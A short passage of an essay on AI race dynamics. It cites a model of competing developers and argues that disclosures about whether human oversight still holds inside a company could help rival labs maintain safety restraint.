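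This makes better information one of the easier ways to protect restraint, but its effect depends on what the information is about. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. OpenAI's decision to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could have that effect. Evaluators who work inside a company can instead report whether its people still make the decisions it says they make, and how much time that takes. From such a report, a rival would learn that it isn't the only one holding back and how little it would gain by abandoning restraint.
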